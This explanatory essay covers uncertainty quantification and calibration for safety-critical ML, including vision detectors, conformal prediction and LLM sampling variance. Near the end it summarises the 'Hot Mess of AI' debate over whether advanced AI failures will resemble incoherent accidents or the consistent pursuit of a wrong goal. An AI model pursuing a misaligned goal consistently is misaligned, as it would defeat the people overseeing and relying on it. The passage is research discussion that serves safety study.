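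Adjusting a model's confidence in advance does not solve the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests 16 models on satellite images obscured by cloud. Temperature scaling, which rescales confidence by a constant fitted to clear images, left one group of models with a calibration error of 0.40 under heavy cloud. Replacing the final layer with one based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under severe shift but increased it on clear images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead changes the model so that its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data, and reports better calibration than existing methods on real and artificial data.

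### A separate term for the domain

Bensalem and colleagues list distribution shift among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas most other researchers treat it as epistemic. Each classification suits different cases. When night driving increases, the detector's epistemic uncertainty about any given frame stays the same, but ambiguous frames become more common, so the average aleatoric uncertainty rises. The uncertainty about a new scooter is epistemic. In the town where people step out from behind vans, the uncertainty is partly aleatoric and partly epistemic.

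Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, avoid the choice by adding a third kind, domain uncertainty. For training inputs *X* with outcomes *Y*, a new input *x*\* with outcome *y*\*, and possible models *M*, they write

p(*x*\*, *y*\* | *X*, *Y*) = p(*x*\* | *X*) · ∫ p(*M* | *x*\*, *X*, *Y*) · p(*y*\* | *x*\*, *X*, *Y*, *M*) d*M*

This is the chain rule of probability. The factor p(*x*\* | *X*) is the domain term, which is how likely the new input is given the training inputs. Inside the integral, p(*M* | …) is the epistemic term, which describes how plausible each model is. The last factor is the aleatoric term, which describes the spread of outcomes under one model. The domain term does not involve the outcome or the model.

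Brando and colleagues show why ensembles cannot replace the domain term. In their example, networks fit a curve with a gap in the data. There is an obvious path between the points on either side, so all the networks draw nearly the same line across the gap. Their disagreement is therefore low there, even though the gap contains no data. The domain term is also low there, but a low domain term correctly marks the input as unusual.

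They also suggest using the largest of the three uncertainties to choose a remedy. If it is aleatoric, the inputs probably lack a relevant variable. If it is epistemic, the type of model may be too restrictive, and if it is domain uncertainty, the data have probably changed. Aldomà and colleagues found that weighting predictions by the true probability of each image clearly helped, but that probability is not available when the model is in use, and it is hard to estimate. They cite work by Nalisnick and colleagues in which image models gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

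Even a perfect domain term would not restore the match with the failure categories. It would mark the scooter as unusual, but it would also mark a rare scene that the detector handles perfectly. It would miss the shift in the town, where the images are the same and only their meaning has changed. It would also give each night frame the same value as before, no matter how many the car met. Aldomà and colleagues concede that the combined probability does not show whether a low value comes from the input, the model or noise. The domain term is most useful as a warning, much like the scope estimate in an uncertainty wrapper, that the car has left the conditions for which its other figures hold.

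### Events outside the developers' model

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020), two engineers from the car supplier Bosch, propose a different third kind. They call it ontological uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the world. They explain it with a universe of two planets. An astronomer who records only how often each planet is in each place faces aleatory uncertainty about where it is now. Epistemic uncertainty arises if the planets are lumpy and the astronomer's equations treat them as points. The uncertainty is ontological if a third planet disturbs the orbits and the model doesn't include that planet at all.

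Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they connect epistemic uncertainty with a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty with its correctness, and suggest judging by how surprising an observation is. Their models include those in developers' heads and documents. The new scooter is therefore an ontological problem until someone at the manufacturer thinks of it, when it becomes an epistemic one, even if the detector has not changed.

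Gansch and Adee say that runtime measures such as redundant sensors or uncertainty-aware networks can hardly address ontological uncertainty, because developers can build in only what they know. They recommend restricting where the car may drive, observing the fleet and updating the design when something new appears.

Ontological uncertainty is closer to systematic failure than an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are, because it originates in development and only a design change can remove it. But many systematic failures involve nothing unknown, as when a programmer forgets to check for division by zero. Conversely, a car may brake correctly for an object that its developers never imagined.

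Gansch and Adee also want manufacturers to estimate, before releasing a car, how much ontological uncertainty remains. Suppose test cars still meet one unforeseen kind of object every 10,000 kilometres. The manufacturer could set a limit on that rate, as it would for random failures, but would still have to examine each object and decide whether the design needs to change. The functional insufficiencies of ISO 21448 also require both a limit on their rate and an examination of each case.

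## What miscalibrated estimates do to the correspondence

An engineer who uses a model's confidence in a failure budget assumes that the model is right as often as its confidence implies. This assumption can be false even when driving conditions have not changed. It can also be true on average and still hide a systematic failure.

### Calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if exactly 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other confidence value. Few predictions in a test have exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare averages. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

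ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc_b is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. For example, 1,000 test predictions might fall into two bins. The first has 800 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. The second has 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 75% of them are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

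The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the tester merged these two bins, the average confidence would be 0.89, the accuracy 0.87 and the ECE only 0.02, because overconfidence in one bin would partly cancel underconfidence in the other. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) therefore also reports the Brier score, which needs no bins. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

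The ECE also gives more weight to bins that hold more predictions. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) points out that modern networks put most predictions in the first and last bins. A medical scan can contain over 100 million volume elements, most of them background, so easy background predictions dominate the ECE. The paper proposes weighting all bins equally, which would raise the error in the example to 0.075.

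### Calibrated on average but wrong at night

Suppose a detector makes 95,000 predictions by day and 5,000 by night, all with a confidence of 0.99. It is right 99.8% of the time by day and 83.8% of the time by night.

| | Predictions | Errors | Stated error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95,000 | 190 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Night | 5,000 | 810 | 1% | 16.2% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

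All the predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.99, so the ECE is zero. But at night the model is wrong sixteen times as often as its confidence implies.

If the error budget were 2%, the engineer would accept this model and treat its 1% as a random rate. But 81% of the errors come from night frames, which make up only 5% of the test, and the network would repeat each error if it were given the same frame again. These errors are systematic and have an identifiable cause. A delivery company that drives only at night would see an error rate of 16.2%, which exceeds even the SIL 1 limit.

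The average error rate only loosely limits the error rate within a group. If the overall error rate is ε and a group makes up a share π of the data, the group's error rate can be as high as ε/π, which happens when all the errors fall in that group. With ε = 1% and π = 5%, that is 20%. At the same overall error rate, the model could be wrong on every example in a group that makes up 1% of the data.

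Good calibration does not show that a model's remaining errors are aleatoric. A detector that gives every frame 99% confidence and is wrong on 1% of frames is well calibrated, but its confidence gives no information about any particular frame. Its errors could all be epistemic, correctable by training on more night images.

Engineers can calculate the calibration error separately for day and night. A stricter condition, multicalibration, requires calibration in many groups at once. But someone has to choose the groups, so weaknesses that nobody has thought of won't be tested. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) instead estimates where a model is overconfident or underconfident across the whole range of inputs. This differs from looking for regions with many errors, because a model can be equally accurate in two regions but overconfident in only one.

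The labels can also hide aleatoric uncertainty. If seven of ten annotators call a picture "pedestrian" and the tester accepts the majority label as the truth, a model that reports 100% confidence in that label on all such pictures will look perfectly calibrated, because the majority label leaves out the annotators' disagreement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes such ambiguity as both a property of the task and a source of calibration error that earlier work had not addressed.

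### Temperature scaling

Concern about calibration grew after Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score a_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers divide all the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the conversion:

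p_k = exp(a_k / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

They choose T on labelled data held out from training. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. With two classes and T = 2, for example, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The most probable class stays the same, so the model makes the same errors as before.

Temperature scaling would not help the detector in the day and night example, because a single temperature cannot correct two groups that have the same scores but different accuracy. A temperature of about 2.8 would give the night frames the correct confidence of 0.838, but it would give the day frames the same confidence, although the model is right on 99.8% of them.

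Temperature scaling often works well on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 and that of a Vision Transformer from 0.038 to 0.021. Unlike the networks of 2017, ConvNeXt and the two other newer models were underconfident.

Distortion generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it offset this underconfidence when Hekler and colleagues distorted the images. The newer models' ECE fell even though they made more errors, and an engineer who watched only the ECE would have thought that they were improving. Recalibration on clean images removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of distortion. For one of the newer models, EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of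 distortion and by 0.034 at the highest.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained models on skin images and then distorted the images, calibration and accuracy got worse together, even for newer types of model. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on calibration results from general photographs.

### Missed objects and calibration error

An object detector's ECE usually covers only the objects that the detector reports. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in clear conditions, fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the results for four of the detectors. The detection score is mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false reports.

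| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Fall in detection score at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the clear scenes and 36% of those in the night scenes, yet its calibration error was lower at night. People the detector misses completely have no confidence value, so the calibration error doesn't include them. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence is more reliable than that of the other detectors. This is true for the objects the detectors report, but the missed people matter most when a car relies on the detector. The clear and night images came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in detection.

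*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar result by Kuzucu and colleagues, who measured calibration and accuracy on the same detections, the ones a deployed system would act on. A recalibration method improved the confidence values in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that temperature scaling lacks. The model outputs a set of possible answers, and the set contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. For a pedestrian detector and α = 0.01, the method works as follows:

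1. Developers take 999 labelled frames that they did not use for training. Each frame's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a high score means a bad prediction.
2. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new frame, the system outputs every class whose score would be at or below the limit.

If the new frame is exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The score therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the correct class. This holds for any model, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

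With two classes, the sets may give little information. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) points out that a system can reach 90% coverage by naming only the right class in 80% of cases, only the wrong one in 10% and both in 10%. Another system can reach the same coverage by naming both classes in 90% of cases and only the wrong one in the rest, but a car using it would have to slow down almost all the time.

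A larger problem for safety is that the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, so errors can be concentrated in some groups, as they can under average calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin classifier with 90% coverage overall, which might cover 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients if black patients made up 5% of the total. In their own experiment on skin images, the overall guarantee held, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other class, including melanoma. On tissue images from other hospitals, the overall guarantee failed until they recalibrated with 1,000 of the new images.

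Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*. Coverage was too low for high-risk patients in 57 of the 68 combinations of patient group, model and target examined, even though average coverage was as promised. For groups defined by clinical risk, the average shortfall was 6.1 percentage points.

Rare groups have little data, which limits the obvious remedy of calibrating each group separately. In one of Zhong and colleagues' data sets, a shared limit covered 95.6% of the forecasts for patients with two copies of a high-risk gene, against a target of 95%. A separate limit for this group covered only 57.8%, because so few of these patients were available for calibration. Pooling data across several rounds of calibration raised coverage to 93.3% but made the forecast ranges much wider. *Stochastic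 Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also found that finer calibration often produced larger prediction sets, and that its results varied more with the random seed and the data split.

A group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples before its limit can be finite, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 9,999 for 99.99%. To get the stricter guarantee for heavy rain at night, an engineer would need almost 10,000 independent frames from those conditions, and as many again for every other group. No method can extend the guarantee to each individual kind of input without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that for continuous data any such method must produce ranges of infinite average length.

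### How many trials a rare failure rate needs

Many safety targets are far below the calibration errors in these experiments. The lowest ECE that Mahin and colleagues measured was 0.0125, which is 125 times the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001. A model can also have a tiny ECE and still fail much too often. If every prediction had a confidence of 0.9999 and the true error rate were 0.001, the model would be wrong ten times as often as stated, with an ECE of only 0.0009. Ten equal bins would group these predictions with all others above 0.9. Researchers therefore seldom measure calibration in the range that matters most for safety.

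To measure it, they would need a very large test. If a system's probability of failure is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). For 95% confidence that the probability is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

For *p* = 0.0001, this requires about 30,000 trials without failure, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. IEC (2000) gives the same formula in an annex to IEC 61508 on software with a history of use. Its table requires 30,000 failure-free demands for SIL 3, ten times as many as that level's upper limit of 0.001 would require.

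A good system may fail this test. If its true probability of failure were 0.00005, half the limit, it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. To give this system an 80% chance of passing at the same 95% confidence, the test needs about 194,000 trials and must allow up to 12 failures.

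The formula is valid only if the trials follow the same distribution as demands in use, the trials are independent, and the testers notice every failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) shows that a small difference can violate the first condition. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the operating history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on satellite positioning, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

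Frames from the same video are often not independent. At ten frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but these frames may show only a few hundred people, each many times. Testers who counted each frame as an independent trial would greatly overstate their evidence.

Overlap between training and test data can do similar damage by making a network appear better calibrated than it is. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compared testing on new patients with testing on data split by image, where the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. For ResNet50, the ECE was 0.0321 on new patients and 0.0034 with the overlap. For the other three networks, the ECE was four to six times as high on new patients as with the overlap. A car manufacturer that put frames from one journey into both sets would risk overestimating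 calibration in the same way.

### When the model and its uncertainty estimate fail together

An uncertainty estimate usually comes from the network it is meant to monitor, or from another network trained on the same images. If the network's internal features don't distinguish a person in a dark coat from the dark wall behind them, the detector misses the person, and nothing in those features raises the uncertainty estimate.

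This happens in the day and night example, where the detector's accuracy falls at night but its confidence does not. An alarm set to go off below a confidence of 0.95 would miss all 810 night errors. Suppose an engineer had tested the alarm on artificially blurred images and found that it missed one error in ten. Multiplying the night error rate of 16.2% by 0.1 would give undetected errors on 1.6% of night frames, but the real figure is 16.2%. The estimate is valid only if the alarm works as well on the detector's real errors as on its errors on blurred images.

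Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. IEC warns that even separately written programs can fail together, for example because of a fault in their common specification. A learned estimator can share its specification, training images and labels with the model it monitors. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022), Sicking, Akila and colleagues therefore treat the estimator as a component with its own requirements and tests. They test for systematic weaknesses, especially in safety-critical scenes and at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data. For the worst cases they point to the expected tail loss, since an average such as the ECE can hide them.

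A monitor that uses a different source of information is less likely to share the fault. In the example, a simple light sensor would identify every night frame, but not which of them the detector got wrong.

### A useful threshold or a truthful probability?

Aravantinos and Schlicht answer much of this by arguing that, to detect faults, engineers only need to know whether the uncertainty has passed a threshold. In their view, engineers can measure how many faults the threshold catches without interpreting the uncertainty value itself.

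Suppose two versions of the pedestrian detector make the same 200 errors in 10,000 frames. The first outputs accurate error probabilities, which average 2%. The second outputs one tenth of each value, so its average is 0.2%. With a threshold one tenth as high, the second version flags the same frames and has the same diagnostic coverage, so the ranking of the frames is enough for detection. But an engineer who used the averages in a failure budget would place the first version in the SIL 1 range and the second in the SIL 2 range, although they fail equally often.

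Experiments with medical images confirm that ranking and calibration can change separately. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), recalibration reduced the ECE by 54% to 77% and left the models' ability to rank images by class almost unchanged. On corrupted skin images, two models still separated the classes well, but their ECE rose by about 0.1. Across all the combinations tested, the losses of ranking ability and calibration had a correlation of only 0.63.

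The reply has a weak point even for detection, because the threshold is a fixed number. If the estimates were accurate by day but ten times too low at night, a night frame with a 20% chance of error would get an estimate of 2% and go unflagged under a 5% threshold. The ranking would be correct within the day frames and within the night frames, but not across both. Engineers can do without accurate probabilities, but they still need a given estimate to correspond to the same chance of error in all conditions.

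In a budget, too, the engineer can use the measured rate of undetected errors instead of the model's probabilities. But Aravantinos and Schlicht limit their argument to detecting faults, and they note that robots also use probabilities to combine data from several sensors. If a camera's estimate of the chance of a pedestrian is ten times too low, the combined estimate will also be too low, and counting flagged frames will not correct it.

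## Language models that sample their answers

A large language model with fixed parameters may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, whereas a pedestrian detector with fixed parameters makes the same mistake every time it receives the same frame. Because the language model's errors can vary between identical trials, as relay failures do, they look like the best candidate for random failure in software.

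### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token, and the software divides the scores by a temperature T and turns them into probabilities, as in temperature scaling. A random number generator then picks a token according to these probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. T therefore affects the answer, whereas in a classifier it changes only the stated confidence.

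Suppose that at a temperature of T = 1 the right token has a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one has 0.3. At T = 0.5 the wrong token's probability falls to 0.16, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.40. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so it never picks the wrong one.

Setting the temperature to zero makes other errors permanent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one token each, and the right token has a probability of 0.7 on 80 of them and 0.3 on the other 20. At temperature 1, the model makes 38 errors on average, and they differ from one run to the next. At temperature 0, it makes 20 errors, always on the same questions.

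Developers choose to include this randomness, partly because it makes text more varied. It does not come from worn hardware, so the resulting errors are systematic failures under IEC 61508. It also does not come from noise in the world, since many of the questions have one certain answer. But if developers applied the entropy formula to a single model, it would count all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, because it counts uncertainty as epistemic only when the predictions of several models differ.

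### Different answers at temperature zero

Models often return different texts for the same request even with the random choice switched off, when the text should always be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

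The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds each 4 away. It calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, so the order of additions affects the result. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the text then differs too.

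A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines therefore rejects many engineers' explanation that answers vary because parallel processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

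Variation at temperature zero is thus another case of deterministic software with random inputs, because the input includes other users' requests, which no single user can see. To reproduce a wrong answer, an investigator may need a record of the batch as well as the question, and also the random numbers if the temperature was above zero.

### Wrong sometimes or wrong every time

Suppose a technician asks a language model how often a shutdown valve needs testing. The manual says every 12 months. In ten samples, the model answers "12 months" seven times and "24 months" three times. The technician also asks how tightly to fasten the valve's bolts, and all ten samples give the figure for an older version of the valve.

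Repeated runs of the language model on the question about the test interval produce a distribution of answers. The pedestrian detector's errors lack this property because, as Aravantinos and Schlicht pointed out, repeated runs of a network on one image produce no distribution. Redundancy also reduces the error rate on the test interval question. If each sample is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of 11 samples is wrong about 8% of the time. More samples would not correct the figure for the bolts, which requires someone to add the current manual to the training data or supply it with the question.

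Both errors are epistemic, because the manual gives both answers and better training could have taught them to the model. But only the error about the bolts repeats every time, so epistemic uncertainty can lead to errors that vary like a relay's failures, even in a single deployed model.

Ten samples give only a rough picture of which pattern an error follows. At 95% confidence, three wrong answers in ten are compatible with a true error rate from about 7% to 65%, and ten wrong answers in ten show only that the rate is at least 74%.

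### Semantic entropy

In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a method in *Nature* for detecting answers that vary. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by their research group, explains that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of wrong answer, although the causes may differ. The method is aimed at confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model samples again. It has three steps:

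1. The system asks the model the same question several times.
2. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "12 months" and "once a year" belong together. Another language model can judge whether two answers imply each other.
3. It calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. A high value means that the model keeps changing its answer.

For the question about the test interval, the groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Without the grouping, ten correct answers in ten different wordings would give 3.3 bits and a false alarm.

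The semantic entropy is zero for the question about the bolts, as it is for a question that the model always answers correctly. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He considered confident, systematic failures the most dangerous.

The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes semantic entropy probes, a later method from Oxford that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, so the system doesn't need to generate many answers. But developers train the probes to predict semantic entropy, so even a perfect probe would assign a semantic entropy of zero to the wrong figure for the bolts. Comparing the answers of different models can help with such errors, but only to a limited extent, because language models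 often choose the same wrong option.

### Bias and variance across repeated answers

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error varies between attempts. They applied a version of the bias-variance formula to repeated answers from one fixed model, instead of to separately trained models. Bias is then the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. They set the noise term to zero, so aleatoric uncertainty does not account for any randomness in their results.

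The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. On the science and general knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt differed for each sample, so some of the measured variance comes from changed inputs and not from sampling.

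The share of the error due to variance, which Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence", increased with the length of the models' reasoning, partly because models reason longer about hard questions. To control for difficulty, they also split the attempts at each question into two halves, one with shorter reasoning and one with longer. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but variance made up more of the error in the longer one.

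Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share of variance on easy questions and a higher share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a test with 320 samples per question from o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If variance causes 80% of the error, averaging eight answers cuts the total error to 30% of the original, but no amount of averaging can bring it below 20%. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world. A system cannot close a valve eight times and average the results, though it can compare eight answers about the valve before anyone uses them.

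From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong disagreed. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results justify no conclusions about superintelligent systems.

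In the discussion below the post, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of its writing had overstated the implications. It defended the finding about longer tasks as extremely robust. It also maintained that an error that varies between attempts is less worrying than a consistent error of the same kind, because the model would not pursue the same wrong goal each time.

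*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that the effect of longer reasoning may be a property of the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible steps can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines kinds of failure that have different causes and remedies.

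The dispute over causes matters less to an engineer who only wants to know whether repeated sampling will help, because averaging reduces variance whatever its origin. The objection about ratios is more serious, because variance's share of the errors can rise even as the model becomes safer. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while variance's share rises from half to nine tenths, errors from variance still fall from 5% to 0.9%, and errors from bias fall from 5% to 0.1%. A failure budget should therefore be based on these absolute rates.

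### Testing for consistency

The usual accuracy score does not distinguish the two error patterns. A model that is wrong 30% of the time on a tenth of the questions has an error rate of 3%, and so does a model that is always wrong on 3% of the questions. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the model with varying errors scores 92.4% and the one with repeated errors scores 97%.

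*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used this kind of test on 18 models. Its 544 tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture or reading the colours of letters in a sign, are easy for people. They form 136 families, each with an original task and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model attempted every task six times.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. But when a model had to be right four times on each of the four tasks in a family, 16 answers in all, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

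Much of the fall has a cause other than randomness in the models' answers. The table divides the outcomes of four attempts at one task, based on Kelly and colleagues' results.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all four times | Sometimes right | Wrong all four times | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 80.5% |
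| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was right all four times on 97.5% of tasks. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every task, that figure would have been only 91.5%, so almost all its errors repeat, as the error about the bolts does. Its family score is lower mainly because one task it always gets wrong is enough to fail a family. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, makes many more errors that occur in only some attempts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from tasks a model failed in all six attempts, and half from tasks it failed in only some.

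Repeated errors can still be hard to foresee. A model that failed one task in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so a small change of wording or layout could turn a reliable success into a reliable failure. But different models often failed the same task. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three tasks together produced 11 wrong answers. Using a second model as a check would have given little protection on the task that most models failed.

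Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the test does not follow any operational profile, and these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. People working alone without tools got 90.8% of the original tasks right, below the best models' scores on single tries. Nobody tested whether the same people would be right every time.

### Guessing or declining to answer

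A language model can decline to answer a question when it lacks the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. The test's main index penalises wrong answers because, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), scoring without a penalty encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines it as wrong answers divided by all attempts that were not correct, including refusals. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is therefore

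P(wrong answer) = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% answers 20% of questions wrongly. A model with 20% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 10% answers only 8% wrongly. The second model may be the safer choice if the technician can look up the remaining answers in a manual, but a model that declines to answer nearly every question is useless. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 1%.

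Developers can reduce guessing without adding much to a model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly (its hallucination rate), down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. Despite this remaining tendency to guess, GPT-6 Astra had the fourth-best family score in Kelly and colleagues' test, 83.4%, so consistent answers on easy tasks do not imply that a model will decline questions it cannot answer correctly.

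Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version of the test, each run once, so the results do not show how many of the wrong guesses would change if the model answered again.

### When the model can ask a question

Some answers vary because the question is unclear. Suppose the technician asks "How often does this valve need testing?" without naming the type. If the valve has a 12-month interval in 60% of such cases and a 24-month interval in the other 40%, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. More training would not reduce it, so it is aleatoric given only this text. But the model can output the question "Which type is it?", and the technician's answer removes the uncertainty.

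In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use cases like this to argue that the aleatoric-epistemic division fits interactive models poorly. At any point in a conversation, the text so far cannot resolve some of the uncertainty, which suggests that this uncertainty is aleatoric. Yet the model can still get more information by asking the user or searching a database, which suggests that it is epistemic. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they describe a third reading in which the uncertainty is epistemic while the model is still asking questions and aleatoric once it stops, at least until it generates another question.

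A chatbot can turn irreducible uncertainty into reducible uncertainty during use, with the same parameters and the same kind of input, whereas a car designer who does so by adding a radar needs a new design. Kirchhof and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose model may lack information about which task the user has in mind. They want researchers to study how models can detect missing information, choose useful questions and explain in words which answers remain possible and why.

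They also present the opposing case and accept part of it. The two terms are still useful during training, especially for choosing which data to label, as long as researchers define them exactly. Numerical estimates are also better than explanations when another program has to act on the uncertainty, for example by rejecting every answer whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

Another reply is that the division still works if engineers specify what the model may do before it answers. The missing valve type is a source of aleatoric uncertainty if the model may not ask questions, but the uncertainty is reducible if the model may ask and the user knows the type. The label then depends on the rules of the conversation, much as it depends on the choice of sensors in a car.

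A failure can be systematic even when the uncertainty is labelled aleatoric. Suppose the model always gives the answer for the more common valve, "12 months", without asking which valve the technician means. It will be wrong for 40% of these questions, at a steady rate but at unpredictable times, and the uncertainty given the text is aleatoric. The cause is still a design that lets the model answer before the technician has specified the valve, and developers can remove it by making the model ask.
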